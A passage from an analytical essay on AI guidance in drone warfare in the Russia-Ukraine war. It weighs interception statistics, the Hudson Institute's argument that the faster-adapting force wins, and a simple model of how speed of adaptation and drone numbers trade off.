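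There are few measured results for AI guidance. The US Army War College article reports that the Bumblebee, a drone that steers itself in the final attack, had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, but the article gives no success rate. Russia claimed that 77.7% of its Lancet attack drones, some of which had onboard chips for automatic targeting, hit their targets up to mid-2024. According to Libertad Digital (2026), Ukraine said it stopped 91% of Lancets and Molniyas, a cheaper type of drone, in one week of autumn 2026 (7,225 of 7,947).

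Defences may have improved greatly between those dates, but the two figures come from opposing sides and measure different things. Neither figure compares the same drone with and without AI guidance. In the long-range campaign, the jets brought higher speed, higher altitude and better guidance at about the same time, so we can't tell from the interception rates how much the guidance contributed.

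No one has published a test of compute alone either, such as a trial of the same interceptor with a faster chip. A faster chip could analyse more pictures in those two seconds, but it would not help an interceptor that is too slow to reach the target. It also would not help if cloud hid the target, because most interceptors still require visual contact, according to Geekweek.

### Whether the faster learner wins

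In *The Quick and the Dead*, a report from the Hudson Institute think tank, Clark, Crone and Patt (2026) argue that a force that adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively beat one with superior firepower. They describe a loop in which a military collects combat data, uses it to change its software, equipment or tactics, and gets the changes to its units before the enemy can respond. The advantage comes from shortening the time between one battle and the next version of the force, rather than from making faster decisions during a battle. In their view, AI without this loop only speeds up thinking within the same bottlenecks.

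The report's main example is the Black Sea, where a small Ukrainian force kept improving its naval drones and denied Russia's fleet access to open water. This fits the argument, but Ukraine was also using Western cruise missiles in that period, so faster learning may not fully explain the result. The report's more general evidence is an analytical model, which shows that the mechanism can work under the model's assumptions.

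The drone campaign supports a weaker version of the claim. Each side's advantage faded as the other responded, and the increase to 7,500 launches a month achieved less than changes in equipment did. But adaptation took longer than the "weeks" that Molloy and others describe. Investigators found the first wreckage of a jet drone in early 2024, Russia began mass-producing the Geran-4 in January 2026, and large numbers of jet drones arrived that summer. Five months later, Ukraine was still stopping fewer jet drones than propeller drones. Engineers can change a radio frequency or software in weeks, but a new engine and the factory to build it take much longer.

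Ukraine's recovery against the jet-powered drones was also only partly due to learning. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* reports in late October that fighter aircraft played a significant role. Some of the new interceptor drones under test had shot down dozens of the jet-powered drones, but Russia was launching thousands of them. Ukraine had so far relied heavily on repurposing expensive existing weapons.

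A simple calculation shows how speed of adaptation and mass can substitute for each other. Suppose an attacker introduces a new drone every six months. The defence stops 60% of the new drones until it has adapted and 90% afterwards. If it takes *d* months to adapt, the average share that gets through is

(0.4·d + 0.1·(6 − d)) / 6

A defender who adapts in three months lets 25% of drones through, and one who adapts in one month lets 15% through. Against the faster defender, the attacker needs 67% more drones to get the same number through. Faster adaptation helps the defender a lot in this example, but an attacker with enough factories can make up for it. The Hudson Institute's stronger claim holds only if the attacker can't afford the extra drones or the defender's lead in speed keeps growing.

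Researchers could check the claim by recording when each side introduces a change and how long the interception rate takes to recover. With enough cases, they could test whether the side that responds faster does better when numbers and spending are similar. This would be difficult in a single war, because a country with more money can usually adapt faster and buy more weapons.

New interceptors offer a more direct test of one upgrade. Ukraine had ordered more than 1,000 of them by October 2026, and 22 teams were working on high-speed models. If some regions receive the new interceptors before others, researchers could compare how the interception rate for jets changes in regions with and without them over the same weeks. Changes in Russian equipment that affect the whole country would largely cancel out. Russia could still distort the comparison by sending its jets around the regions with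 the new interceptors, so researchers would also have to track the routes, as Texty did over Kyiv.
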